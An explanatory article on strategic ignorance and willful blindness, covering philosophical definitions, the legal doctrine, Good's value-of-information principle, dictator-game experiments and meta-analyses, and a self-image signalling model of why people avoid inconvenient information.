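# Strategic Ignorance and Willful Blindness: Choosing Not to Know in Order to Avoid Responsibility

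## What does it mean to choose not to know?

Strategic ignorance is the practice of choosing not to learn available information because having it would create an obligation, a burden or blame. Economists use that term, while philosophers more often write of "willful ignorance" and lawyers of "willful blindness". Under the legal doctrine of willful blindness, a court may treat deliberate ignorance of a fact as knowledge of it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, connect the practice with corporate fraud, the Watergate scandal and the Holocaust. They recall that top executives of Enron, the energy company, told its lawyers not to inquire into its accounting and later argued at trial that their ignorance of any fraud should clear them.

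A stock example is Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments. In *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer (1970) recounts that his friend Karl Hanke, the Nazi party's regional chief in Lower Silesia, visited him in the summer of 1944. Speaking haltingly, Hanke advised him never to accept an invitation to inspect a concentration camp in Upper Silesia. Hanke said he had seen something there that he was not permitted to describe and could not have described anyway. Speer did not ask Hanke, Himmler or Hitler about it, "for I did not want to know what was happening there". He wrote that his motive was "fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course". Speer believed the camp had been Auschwitz.

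The passage is doubtful as biography. In a letter of December 1971 to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, Speer admitted that he was present on 6 October 1943 when Himmler, the head of the SS, announced that all Jews would be killed, as the Mail & Guardian reported in *Letter proves Speer knew of Holocaust plan* (2007). That was at least eight months before Hanke's visit. If the letter is true, Speer already knew of the plan by the summer of 1944, and the memoir's claim of ignorance is false. The state of mind it describes is still a useful example. In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, the philosopher Lynch takes Speer at his word for the sake of argument and bases a definition on his account.

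Read that way, the passage meets four conditions. Speer suspected the fact, since Hanke's warning made little sense unless something terrible was going on. A minister of his rank could have found out with reasonable effort. He chose not to, and he did so because knowing would have obliged him to change course, or incriminated him if he did not.

The suspicion can be neither too strong nor too weak. Lynch argues that someone who already believes the fact is hardly ignorant of it, and that someone confident it is false has nothing to avoid. The suspicion also needs some basis. Lynch imagines a hypochondriac who avoids the doctor because a fortune-teller has alarmed him about his health. He does have the disease he fears, but nobody would expect him to seek a test because of a fortune-teller's warning. According to Simons (2022), every version of the legal doctrine of willful blindness also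 includes the defendant's suspicion that the incriminating fact exists.

Choosing not to know can take effort. A person who would normally be told something has to change the subject, or hint to subordinates that they should keep certain matters to themselves.

Many people avoid knowledge for reasons that have nothing to do with duty or blame. Lynch describes a father who stays out of court while the prosecution presents the details of his daughter's murder. He avoids the details deliberately, but knowing them would not oblige him to do anything, and the reproach in "willful ignorance" does not fit him. Lynch handles such cases by adding a requirement that the person should know the fact, or at least arguably should. Spiekermann (2013) argues in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people have a duty to inquire when evidence is easy to get and would let a well-meaning person act better.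 His example is a frequent flyer who accepts a norm against needless emissions but avoids the emissions figures for air travel and enjoys reading about how efficient planes have become.

Lynch also requires that the suspected fact be true. This fits the word "ignorance", since nobody can be ignorant of a falsehood, but it describes conduct less well. Two people who each leave an envelope unopened for the same reason have done the same thing, even if only one of them was right about what was inside.

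A rival account, in Wieland's *Willful Ignorance* (2016), does not require suspicion. It holds that ignorance is willful when a person could and should have considered some truth which implies that somebody is acting wrongly, but does not consider it because that would be inconvenient. Wieland tests the account on a banker who wants the bank's profits to continue and insists on not hearing how it makes them, a mother who loves her son and never asks how he can afford his expensive gifts because she would rather not learn that he deals drugs, and a university administrator who refuses to investigate a harassment complaint in order to hide a past failure. The account also covers a slaveholder in antiquity who may never have noticed that she was avoiding a question. But without a suspicion, it is very hard to tell a person who dodged a question from one to whom it never occurred, so the narrower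 definition, which requires suspicion, is more useful to experimenters and courts.

The idea goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when Thomas Aquinas, whom Wieland cites as an early source, wrote of "affected" ignorance, which a person wants either as an excuse for sin or so that nothing will hold him back from sinning. A popular but poor illustration is the story of Horatio Nelson, who is supposed to have put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen in 1801 and said he could not see the signal to break off the action. In the usual telling, an officer had already reported the signal, so Nelson knew about it and was pretending.

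### Neighbouring kinds of ignorance

Suppose a landlord is about to let a flat with an old gas boiler that leaks carbon monoxide. The last tenant complained of headaches. The gas company offers a free inspection, but the landlord declines it because a bad result would oblige him to buy a new boiler. His refusal is strategic ignorance, though it might not be if a few details were different.

A landlord who doesn't know that a boiler is faulty is innocently ignorant if an engineer passed it the week before and nobody has complained. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires suitable knowledge as well as control over one's actions, which is why innocent ignorance normally excuses people.

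If the only available test would use up a person's savings, he would be ignorant because inquiry costs too much. But it is hard to judge when an inquiry is too much to expect. Lynch considers a shopper who wonders whether a toothbrush comes from a disreputable company. One internet search would settle it, but a shopper obliged to search for the toothbrush would have to do the same for everything else in the basket, and all those searches together may be an unreasonable burden even though each is easy. Wieland, by contrast, is willing to treat ordinary consumers as willfully ignorant of the conditions in which the goods they buy are made.

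A landlord who forgets to book the inspection is careless. Lynch borrows a more serious case from the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight with a procedure he would have known to modify if he had read the latest issue of a medical journal, as he should have. The doctor is at fault for not knowing, but he had no wish to stay ignorant.

People most often confuse strategic ignorance with self-deception. The landlord who declines the inspection avoids getting evidence, whereas the self-deceived landlord mishandles evidence he already has. He tells himself that the tenant was a complainer and that everyone gets headaches, and he ends up believing that the boiler is sound. A person can knowingly choose not to find out and keep doing so, but nobody can recognise a belief as self-deception and go on holding it undisturbed. In practice, as Lynch grants, one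 easily turns into the other. Speer, for example, might have begun by not asking and then decided that Hanke was easily shocked.

Plausible deniability can mean hiding what one knows, as when a landlord reads an inspector's report, burns it and lies by saying that nobody told him. Strategic ignorance can make a denial true, which is much of its appeal. In *Contrived Ignorance*, Luban (1999) describes criminal defence lawyers who rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police may have, frame the questions narrowly, and cut off a client who seems eager to confess. Outsiders will often struggle to tell a true denial from a false one, so someone who knew has good reason to claim that he only failed to ask. If Speer's letter is honest, he knew and made that claim.

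Ignorance can also benefit people who never chose it. *Knowing Better* (2024) makes this point about members of dominant social groups, whose ignorance spares them from reflecting on their privileges even though they often did not choose it.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Mens rea is the legal term for the mental state that an offence requires. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, grades it in four levels, and philosophers have largely adopted the same terms. The landlord acts with purpose if he lets the flat in order to poison the tenant. He acts with knowledge if he doesn't want to harm anyone but is practically certain that the boiler will. He is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and runs it without good reason. He is negligent if he never thinks of the risk but any reasonable landlord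 would have.

The man who turned down the free inspection was aware of the risk, so he is more than negligent and seems at least reckless. But he lacks knowledge, which many offences require. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, therefore treat his kind of case as a dispute about mens rea. People still disagree about whether the law, or anyone else, should treat him as though he had known.

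### Good's principle

The landlord's case is also odd for a reason unrelated to blame. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for people who maximise it, provided that they update their beliefs correctly on new evidence and that their later choice will serve the same aims as their present one. Maximising expected utility means choosing the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. Free information raises expected utility whenever there is some chance that it will lead to a better choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to two forerunners of Good's result, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

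Suppose the landlord thinks there is a one-half chance that the boiler leaks, and that a leaking boiler would certainly poison the tenant if he left it in place. A new boiler costs $2,000, and he cares enough about the tenant to count a poisoning as a $6,000 loss. If he decides without an inspection, he replaces the boiler, because a certain loss of $2,000 is better than an average loss of $3,000. If he has the boiler inspected first, he replaces it only if it leaks, so his average loss is $1,000. The value of the information is how much better he expects to do by deciding after learning the fact instead of before, which here is $1,000.

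A free inspection never leaves him worse off, however selfish he is. If he cares nothing for the tenant, he will leave the boiler alone whatever the inspector finds, so the inspection neither helps nor harms him. The same is true if he cares a little and counts the poisoning as a loss of 1.

The general reason is short. Write P(k) for the probability of result k, and EU(a | k) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The two policies are then worth:

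- deciding now: the maximum over a of Σ P(k) × EU(a | k)
- looking first: Σ P(k) × the maximum over a of EU(a | k)

Someone who looks at the evidence before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of having to choose one act for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this person to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each state. Such a government cannot do worse overall than one limited to a single national regime, because it can always set the same regime everywhere.

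Refusing to look is consistent with the principle if the answer would not change what a person does, since that person loses nothing by skipping it. It is harder to explain a landlord who would replace the boiler if he read a bad report, and who declines to have one for that reason. On Good's assumptions he is giving up something of value, so at least one of those assumptions must be false of him.

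Perhaps the information is not free. Ahmed and Salow note that "free" means without any cost, including time and lost opportunities as well as money, and Wheeler reports the traditional view that every supposed exception to the principle involves a hidden cost of learning. Guilt could be such a cost, and so could the heavier penalty a court may impose on a landlord who knew.

Looking may also change the options. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof treats the acts available after the observation as equivalent to those available before. He illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Lou Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The landlord's options may change too. If the boiler is lethal, it harms the tenant just as much whether he suspects the danger or knows of it, but letting the flat with that knowledge is a different act to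 his conscience and to a jury.

Skyrms adds that the decision maker must be certain of choosing well afterwards, by the standards he holds now. A landlord who wants to keep his money, but expects to follow his conscience once he reads the report, lacks this certainty. He avoids the report to keep his later self from acting against his present aims. Economists have studied the same structure in choices that aren't moral. Grossman and van der Weele cite work by Carrillo and Mariotti, who showed that ignorance of a health risk such as smoking can be rational for people whose preferences shift over time.

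Philosophers have also constructed cases in which even a consistent agent should decline a free look. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows its position only to three neighbouring numbers. If the true number is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa, so the glance favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and someone planning to bet on that question does better not to look. The example depends on contested claims about what we learn from imprecise perception, and it has little bearing on a boiler inspection or on the laboratory games in which one free click reveals how a choice will affect someone else.

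## How often do people decline to learn how their choices affect others?

Economists measure strategic ignorance mostly with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Moral wiggle room is uncertainty about consequences that lets a person act selfishly without knowingly doing harm. The game is a version of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides the payoffs for themselves and a passive recipient. The two play once and never learn each other's identity, so a selfish dictator need not fear retaliation.

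In the baseline treatment, as Spiekermann describes it, dictators chose between option A, which paid $6 to the dictator and $1 to the recipient, and option B, which paid $5 to each. Dictators could see all the payoffs, and 74% picked B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

Other dictators played the hidden-information treatment, in which the experimenters concealed the recipient's payoffs but let the dictator reveal them. It had four steps:

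1. The dictators saw their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B.
2. The experimenters told them that the recipient's payoffs were either the same as in the baseline or the other way round, with equal probability.
3. The dictators could click a button, free of charge, to find out which.
4. They chose A or B, whether or not they had clicked.

| Option | If interests conflict | If interests align |
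|---|---|---|
| A | dictator $6, recipient $1 | dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| B | dictator $5, recipient $5 | dictator $5, recipient $1 |

If the two people's interests conflict, the dictator faces the same choice as in the baseline. If they align, A is better for both.

Of these dictators, 44% never clicked to reveal the hidden payoffs. This share is the ignorance rate. Among those who stayed ignorant, 86% took A, accepting an even chance of leaving the recipient with $1. Among those who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25% took A.

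These percentages come from very few people. Feiler, who repeated the experiment for a doctoral dissertation at the California Institute of Technology, gives some of the underlying counts. The baseline had 19 dictators, of whom 14 chose fairly. In the hidden-information treatment, 16 dictators faced a conflict. Eight did not look, and all of them took A. The other eight looked, and two of them took A, so the 25% is two people. Fair choices in a conflict fell from 14 of 19 to 6 of 16. If three of the ten selfish dictators had chosen differently, most of the group would have been fair. The published percentages imply that the treatment had 32 dictators, 14 of whom stayed ignorant. Two of those 14 picked B, which is odd because they gave up a dollar without knowing whether this helped or hurt the recipient.

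Dana, Weber and Kuang also created wiggle room without hiding any payoffs from the dictator. They had two dictators decide together for a third person. Either could guarantee equal shares or leave that to the other. They also told some dictators that a computer might cut them off and pick an option at random, so a recipient who got $1 could not be sure that anyone had chosen it. Dictators were less fair in both treatments too.

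### Why people who would pay to be fair should look

Choosing ignorance is puzzling because looking is free and is useful to anyone who would give up money to be fair. Suppose a dictator values each dollar the recipient gets at α dollars of his own. If he knows their interests conflict, A is worth 6 + α to him and B is worth 5 + 5α, so he picks B if α is above 1/4. If he knows their interests align, A is worth 6 + 5α and B only 5 + α, so he picks A whatever α is.

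Before he knows which case he is in, his expected values are:

- A without looking: 6 + 3α
- B without looking: 5 + 3α
- looking, then picking B in a conflict and A otherwise: ½(5 + 5α) + ½(6 + 5α) = 5.5 + 5α

If the dictator doesn't look, he should take A. Looking adds (5.5 + 5α) − (6 + 3α) = (4α − 1)/2 to his expected payoff, which is positive when α is above 1/4. If α is 0.5, he expects 8 if he looks and 7.5 if he doesn't, so the information is worth 50 cents to him. If α is below 1/4, he will take A whatever he learns, so the information is worth nothing to him.

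The dictators who gain from looking are therefore those who would choose B in the baseline. Since 74% of the baseline group chose B, only about 26% should have been content not to look, yet 44% did not look. Chance could easily produce that gap in groups of 19 and 32 people. The fall in fair choices is better evidence, since making free information optional should not have changed the share of people who chose fairly.

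The puzzle also arises under another way of valuing the recipient's money. Feiler works through a well-known model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike inequality and a dictator who is ahead of the recipient loses β for every dollar of the lead. This dictator prefers B in a known conflict if β is above 1/5, and again everyone who prefers B should look.

Feiler also gives a more general argument from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one outcome to another should also prefer a gamble with some chance of the better outcome to an otherwise identical gamble with the worse outcome in its place. Looking and not looking are two such gambles. Both lead to A if interests align. If interests conflict, a fair dictator picks B after looking but A without looking. Anyone who prefers B in a conflict should therefore prefer to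 look, however small the chance of a conflict.

Spiekermann concludes that theories in which people care only about how much each person gets cannot explain what the dictators did. Knowing must matter to the dictators in some other way, perhaps because they want to keep seeing themselves as good people.

### Repeating the experiment

A more mundane explanation is that clicking takes some effort. A dictator with α = 0.3 gains only ten cents by looking, and a little bother could outweigh that. Larson and Capra (2009) raised this possibility and two others in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original experiment. Dictators who click must wait slightly longer for their money. People also tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which may make it easier to leave a button alone than to refuse information outright.

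Larson and Capra replaced the button with two paper folders, one that would reveal the recipient's payoffs and one that would not. Every dictator had to open one of them, so staying ignorant took as much time and effort as finding out. The dictators then collected their pay from envelopes in private, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and everyone who did so chose A. The experimenters asked the recipients to guess why a dictator might stay ignorant, and one suggested a wish "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

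This experiment was even smaller than the original, with 54 students, half of them recipients. The results fit groups of only nine dictators in each version of the conflict. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028 for the fall in fair choices, meaning that a fall at least this large would have a 2.8% chance of occurring if hiding the payoffs made no difference. With groups of that size, the figure corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.057. Their design answers the complaint about the extra click, but the experiment adds little statistical evidence.

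The original experimenters compared two separate groups, and the baseline group may have contained more fair-minded people. To avoid this problem, Feiler had the same 54 undergraduates play both versions. Feiler also locked the screen for 30 seconds in each round so that nobody could save time by not looking.

| Experiment | Fair choices, conflict known | Fair choices, conflict hidden at first | Ignorance rate |
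|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 38% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Feiler | 59% | 52% | 37% |

Students in Feiler's study were nearly as fair when they could avoid knowing how their choices affected others as when they could not, because most of those who were fair when they knew also chose to find out. When the chance of a conflict was 50%, 28 of the 32 students who had chosen fairly in a known conflict found out. Twenty students did not, but 16 of them had already chosen A, the less fair option, in a known conflict, so the information had no value to them.

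But the fair-minded students were sometimes inconsistent. Feiler varied the payoffs and the chance of a conflict. Across all these rounds, 16 of the 54 students broke the independence axiom at least once by choosing B when they knew of the conflict but declining to look and taking A in another round. They did so most often when a conflict was unlikely. With the original payoffs, 31% of all the students stayed ignorant when the chance of a conflict was 80%, and 46% did when it was 20%. Looking is worth less when a conflict is less likely. For a dictator with α = 0.5, its value drops from 50 cents at even odds to 20 cents at a 20% chance. Looking is still worth something, though, so a fair dictator who declines to look either finds it slightly burdensome or treats a low risk of harm as permission to take A.

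### The pooled results

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of the hidden-information game. It found that 40% of participants avoided learning how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters simply told them the consequences. Vu reports in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that 55% chose altruistically when they knew the consequences and 39% did when they could avoid knowing.

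The fall in altruistic choices suggests that roughly one person in six is altruistic when informed and selfish when able to avoid knowing. That is much less than the 40% who stayed ignorant, and it may include people who were merely inattentive. The 40% alone does not show that anyone was dodging an obligation, because 45% of people choose selfishly even when informed, and they could account for all of the ignorance. If they did, however, altruistic choices would not have fallen, because everyone who cared about the recipient would have looked.

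In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) obtained ignorance rates and sample sizes for 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis that used the original game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant. The median rate was 44%, the same as in the original experiment, which is surprising because that treatment had only 32 dictators. Grossman and Hua drew on the same literature as Vu and colleagues, so their count is not independent confirmation, but it does show how much the results varied. Ignorance rates ranged from 16% to 73%, though more than a third of participants stayed ignorant in 11 of the 14 articles.

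Grossman and Hua also report that the behaviour appears in many versions of the experiment. Experimenters have found it among university students and workers on online platforms, with and without time pressure, and when the recipients were charities instead of individuals. In some experiments, people stayed ignorant even though doing so cost them money.

### Other countries and other recipients

Until recently, nearly all the participants came from a handful of Western countries. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 7,978 people in 20 countries, including Egypt, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Nigeria. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data, which kept them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), 60% of participants chose the option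 better for the stranger when they knew the consequences, compared with 41% when they could avoid knowing. This drop of 19 percentage points is slightly larger than the one in the meta-analysis.

Molho's summary of the results, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, reports that people in all 20 countries made fewer generous choices when they could stay ignorant. About 400 people took part in each country, far more than in the original experiment. The size of the drop varied by country, and Molho leaves the reasons open.

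Some participants in the same study knew the consequences and also knew that the researchers would publish their choices online for the other participants to see. The publicity made almost no difference, though strangers are a weak audience and Molho grants that people who could affect one's reputation might have more influence. The word "guilt" in the study's title is partly an interpretation, since the researchers varied what people knew, not how guilty they felt. It has some support, because participants who scored as more prone to guilt than to shame on a questionnaire responded more strongly to information about the consequences.

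People might also be more willing to stay ignorant when they dislike the person they could harm. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) tested this in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, with 1,698 American Democrats and Republicans on the last two days of the 2022 midterm election campaign. They kept the proportions of the original payoffs. A selfish dictator got $1.80, a fair one got $1.50, and the recipient got $0.30 or $1.50. Some dictators knew the recipient supported their own party, some knew the recipient supported the other party, and some knew nothing about the recipient's politics.

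About 20% of dictators who knew the payoffs were selfish towards a fellow partisan, compared with 40% towards an opponent. When dictators could avoid knowing, selfish choices where interests conflicted rose to about 52% towards fellow partisans and 61% towards opponents. Favouritism towards their own side shrank by about half, because people who would have treated it well now treated it almost as badly as the other side. Republicans accounted for all of this reduction. The chance to stay ignorant raised their rate of selfish choices towards other Republicans by nearly 40 percentage points but had little effect on how they treated Democrats, whereas Democrats became more selfish by similar amounts towards both.

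About two-thirds of dictators chose not to learn how their decision would affect the recipient, whoever the recipient was. This counts against the idea that only indifferent people fail to look. When dictators knew the payoffs, twice as many were selfish towards opponents as towards fellow partisans, so indifference should have led noticeably more of them to avoid the information when facing opponents. Robbett and colleagues think that people may care more about their self-image when they deal with their own side, but they acknowledge that short-sightedness could also keep the rate constant.

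### Meat

Money in an experiment is a poor substitute for the consequences that people avoid in ordinary life, so several researchers have studied information about farm animals, which consumers can easily find and often would rather not have. In a study published in *Animal Welfare*, Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017) surveyed 1,000 people in Oklahoma. About a third admitted to being willfully ignorant about how farmers raise pigs. About a third chose to see a blank screen rather than a picture of how farms house pregnant sows.

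Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, also observed what people ate. They asked students how much they would pay for information about the lives of animals in intensive farming, and students who preferred not to have it could give a negative amount. They then compared the meals of students who received the information with the meals of those who did not, first in the laboratory and later in university canteens.

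Epperson's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2021) gives figures from an earlier version of this work. About 30% of the students avoided the information. Students who received it became about 12 percentage points less likely to choose meat in the laboratory and 6 to 9 points less likely in the canteens. Most of the canteen effect came in the first few days, and after about a week Epperson could no longer distinguish it from zero. In the published version, Epperson and Gerster report that it disappeared within two weeks.

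The students who preferred not to know responded especially strongly when they received the information. Epperson called the evidence for this suggestive in 2021, and the claim is firmer in the published article. Feiler had found nearly the reverse, since most of the students who ignored the payoffs would have taken the selfish option anyway. The students who avoided information about meat are more like the landlord who does not want a bad report on his boiler because he would replace it if he read one. This also makes it hard to change behaviour by offering optional information, because the people it would influence most are the ones who turn it down.

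Unlike the money games, this study has the weakness that details of how animals live on intensive farms can be upsetting in themselves. A student might decline them to avoid distress rather than responsibility. It is also unclear why the effect was short-lived. The students may have forgotten what they learned, or they may have remembered it and stopped minding. Grossman and Hua cite another study of meat eaters, in which Droz and colleagues tested whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms. The results were mixed, and the conclusions depended on details of the design.

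### Where the effect is weak or missing

Some experimenters have looked for strategic ignorance and found little of it. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, donation decisions and settings that involve trust between players. Lind and colleagues used a design close to the original and found that 78% of dictators looked at the hidden payoffs, and that hiding them did not significantly increase selfish choices.

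Nobody has a full explanation for these failures. Country alone cannot be the reason, because Molho and colleagues found the effect in all 20 countries they studied, although Norway was not among them. The charitable setting alone cannot be the reason either, because other experimenters have found strategic ignorance when the money went to charity. Trust games may be different because a player who has already received something from the other person has a clearer obligation to give something back, but this is a guess.

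Small changes in presentation can also greatly affect how many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua report that minor wording changes in pilot studies altered how many people looked. In Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, compared with 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

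## How can ignorance excuse someone who chose it?

A dictator who doesn't press the button knows that he chose not to look. If only selfish people had a reason not to look, then not looking would reveal their selfishness, and nobody could use it to keep a good opinion of himself. Grossman and van der Weele quote the judge in the Enron trial, who told jurors they could find that a defendant knew a fact if he had deliberately closed his eyes to it. Recipients never learned whether a dictator had looked, so the dictator had to convince himself, and he knew more about his own choice than jurors know about a defendant's.

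Grossman and van der Weele argue that choosing ignorance counts against a person, but less heavily than knowingly doing harm. They made this argument in a 2013 working paper, which they revised and published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). They use a signalling model, in which an observer infers something hidden about a person from that person's actions. Here the observer is the person himself, who judges how much he cares about others partly by what he sees himself do.

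### The moves and the payoffs

Suppose a charity asks someone for $1. The gift might do $2 worth of good or none at all, and a free report would settle which. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of the economics of self-image, use a similar case. In Grossman and van der Weele's model, events run in this order:

1. Chance determines W, the good that the gift would do. It equals w with probability p, and otherwise 0.
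2. The person decides whether to read the report.
3. The person gives or keeps the money.
4. An inner judge, who sees what the person learned and did, forms an opinion of him.

The person's utility is

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | signal, action]

- a is 1 if he gives and 0 if he does not, and c is what giving costs him.
- θ is how much he values a dollar's worth of good to others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a dollar of his own).
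- I is 1 if he reads the report and 0 if he does not, and k is the cost of reading it. If the report is hard to avoid, k can be negative.
- E[θ | signal, action] is the judge's best estimate of θ, given what the person learned, which may be nothing, and whether he gave. It equals the average θ of everyone who would have learned and done the same.
- μ is how much he cares about that estimate.

The last term is the self-image concern, the wish to keep seeing oneself as a good person. Without it, this would be an ordinary description of someone who cares somewhat about other people.

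The model has two kinds of people. A share ε are purely selfish, with θ and μ both 0. Grossman and van der Weele cite experiments that put this share at between a fifth and a third. The rest, whom they call social types, care about others to varying degrees and also care about their self-image. Their μ is smaller than c, so none of them would give for self-image alone.

### Who looks and who does not

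Grossman and van der Weele prove that, under certain conditions, the following pattern is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it given the opinions it produces. Social types with θ above a threshold θ* read the report and give if the gift would do good. Social types below θ* keep their money and don't read the report. Purely selfish people always keep their money and read the report only if reading costs them nothing.

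For example, let c = 1, w = 2, p = 0.9 and μ = 0.5. A quarter of people are purely selfish, and the rest have values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let k be just below zero, so that all the selfish people read the report. The threshold is then about 0.368, and the judge's opinions are as follows.

| What the person does | Who does this | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, learns the gift would do good, gives | Social types above 0.368 | 0.68 |
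| Reads, learns the gift would be useless, keeps the money | Social types above 0.368 and all selfish people | 0.45 |
| Does not read, keeps the money | Social types below 0.368 | 0.18 |
| Reads, learns the gift would do good, keeps the money | Selfish people only | 0 |

The last two rows show how chosen ignorance can still excuse someone. Declining to read reflects badly on a person, since the average non-reader has a θ of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for the average social type. But non-readers include people who care a fair amount about others, while those who knowingly keep money that would have done good are all purely selfish. Someone who stays ignorant therefore looks less selfish than someone who knowingly keeps the money.

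If someone with θ = 0.36 does not read the report, he keeps his dollar and has an image worth 0.5 × 0.184, or 0.092. If he reads it, he has a 90% chance of learning that the gift would do good. He would then give, because giving would be worth 0.72 − 1 + 0.342 = 0.062 to him and keeping the money would be worth 0. He has a 10% chance of learning that the gift would be useless, in which case he could keep his dollar with an image worth 0.224. Reading is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.062 + 0.1 × 0.224, or about 0.078, on average, which is less than 0.092, so he does not read.

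The threshold is the θ at which the two policies are worth the same:

0.9 × (2θ − 1 + 0.342) + 0.1 × 0.224 = 0.092

The images in the equation depend on the threshold, so one has to solve for both together. This gives θ = 0.368.

### Sorting, partial excuse and evasion

Three predictions follow from this equilibrium. The first is sorting, meaning that people who choose to look should be more generous than people who receive the same information without asking. In the example, 65% of those who read the report give when the gift would do good, compared with 48% when everyone already knows that it would. If reading took even a little money or effort, selfish people would stop reading, and everyone who still read would give.

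Grossman and van der Weele find support for sorting in an experiment by Fong and Oberholzer-Gee, whose participants could buy information about whether a poor recipient was disabled or a drug addict. Those who bought it gave more to disabled recipients than participants who received it automatically. The original dictator experiment provides weaker support, because dictators who looked and found a conflict were barely fairer than the baseline group, who had no choice about knowing.

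Another prediction is that ignorance is a partial excuse, so a person who keeps the money in ignorance should look better than one who keeps it knowingly, but worse than one who gives. In one of their experiments, Grossman and van der Weele asked recipients to rate dictators on a five-point scale from "very anti-social" to "very social". On average, recipients rated a selfish dictator as more social if he had chosen not to know than if he had knowingly left the recipient with less. The researchers asked recipients because dictators might have rated themselves too favorably, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about self-image.

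The most important prediction for the puzzle in the original experiment is that some people who would act fairly if told the facts will decline to find out. Suppose everyone in the example knows that the gift would do good. Those who keep the money are then the purely selfish and the less caring social types, whose average θ is 0.091, while those who give average 0.677. A person is indifferent between giving and keeping the money when 2θ − 1 + 0.5 × 0.677 = 0.5 × 0.091, which gives θ = 0.354. People with θ between 0.354 and 0.368 therefore give if they are forced to know, and avoid the report if they are not.

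Their behaviour changes because reading a report is weaker evidence of unselfishness than giving away a dollar. Selfish people never give, so giving sets a person apart from them. But selfish people may well read the report out of curiosity, so reading it earns less credit, and some people who were only just willing to read it no longer do. Ehrich and Irwin, whose work Grossman and van der Weele cite, found something similar among consumers, who were reluctant to ask about the ethical attributes of products but used the information when they had it.

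In the example, evasion affects only 1.4% of social types, or about 1% of everyone, far fewer than the one person in six estimated in the meta-analysis. Raising μ to 0.9 and lowering w to 1.2 increases evasion to only 3.6% of everyone. A larger effect requires many people to have values of θ close to the threshold.

Grossman and van der Weele also prove that more people can stay ignorant than would act selfishly if informed, as happened in the original experiment. If all the purely selfish people look, this can happen only when evaders outnumber them. The example does not meet this condition, since evaders are 1% of the population and selfish people are 25%.

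### Why the information is worth less than nothing

Good's principle assumes that getting information leaves the options unchanged, but in this model reading the report changes them. Keeping the dollar is worth 0.092 to a social type who has not read the report, but nothing to one who has read that the gift would do good.

For the man with θ = 0.36, the value of the information is 0.078 − 0.092, or about −0.014. If he cared only about his dollar and the good the gift would do, the information would be worth exactly zero, because he values that good at 72 cents and would keep the dollar whatever the report said. The information has negative value because he expects that reading it would lead him to give, to avoid thinking of himself as purely selfish. He would rather keep the dollar and have a middling opinion of himself. Grossman and van der Weele describe such a person as avoiding what he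 considers, before looking, an overinvestment in generosity.

He can also truthfully tell himself that he would have given if he had known. Not everyone who stays ignorant would have. A social type with θ below about 0.33 would keep the money even after reading that the gift would do good, and would then have to think of himself as purely selfish. He would pay up to about seven cents to avoid the information. For someone with θ = 0.5, who will give and feel good about it, the same report is worth about 24 cents.

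### Two tests

Grossman and van der Weele tested the idea in two experiments, reported in the December 2013 version of their paper. If ignorance is useful because it spares people a revealing choice, it should lose its appeal once they have made that choice. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, the researchers repeated the original experiment with the same payoffs and added a treatment in which dictators had to commit to what they would choose if interests conflicted and what they would choose if interests aligned. They could then click to find out which case was real, but the answer could no longer affect their decision.

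| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Dictators know that interests conflict | 35% choose selfishly (9 of 26) |
| Dictators can look before choosing | 54% stay ignorant |
| Dictators can look only after committing themselves | 26% stay ignorant |

These dictators looked more often when the information was useless, whereas people who care only about who gets what should look more often when it can still guide their choice. The difference between 54% and 26% has a p-value of 0.013 on a one-sided test, which is reasonable evidence for an experiment of this size.

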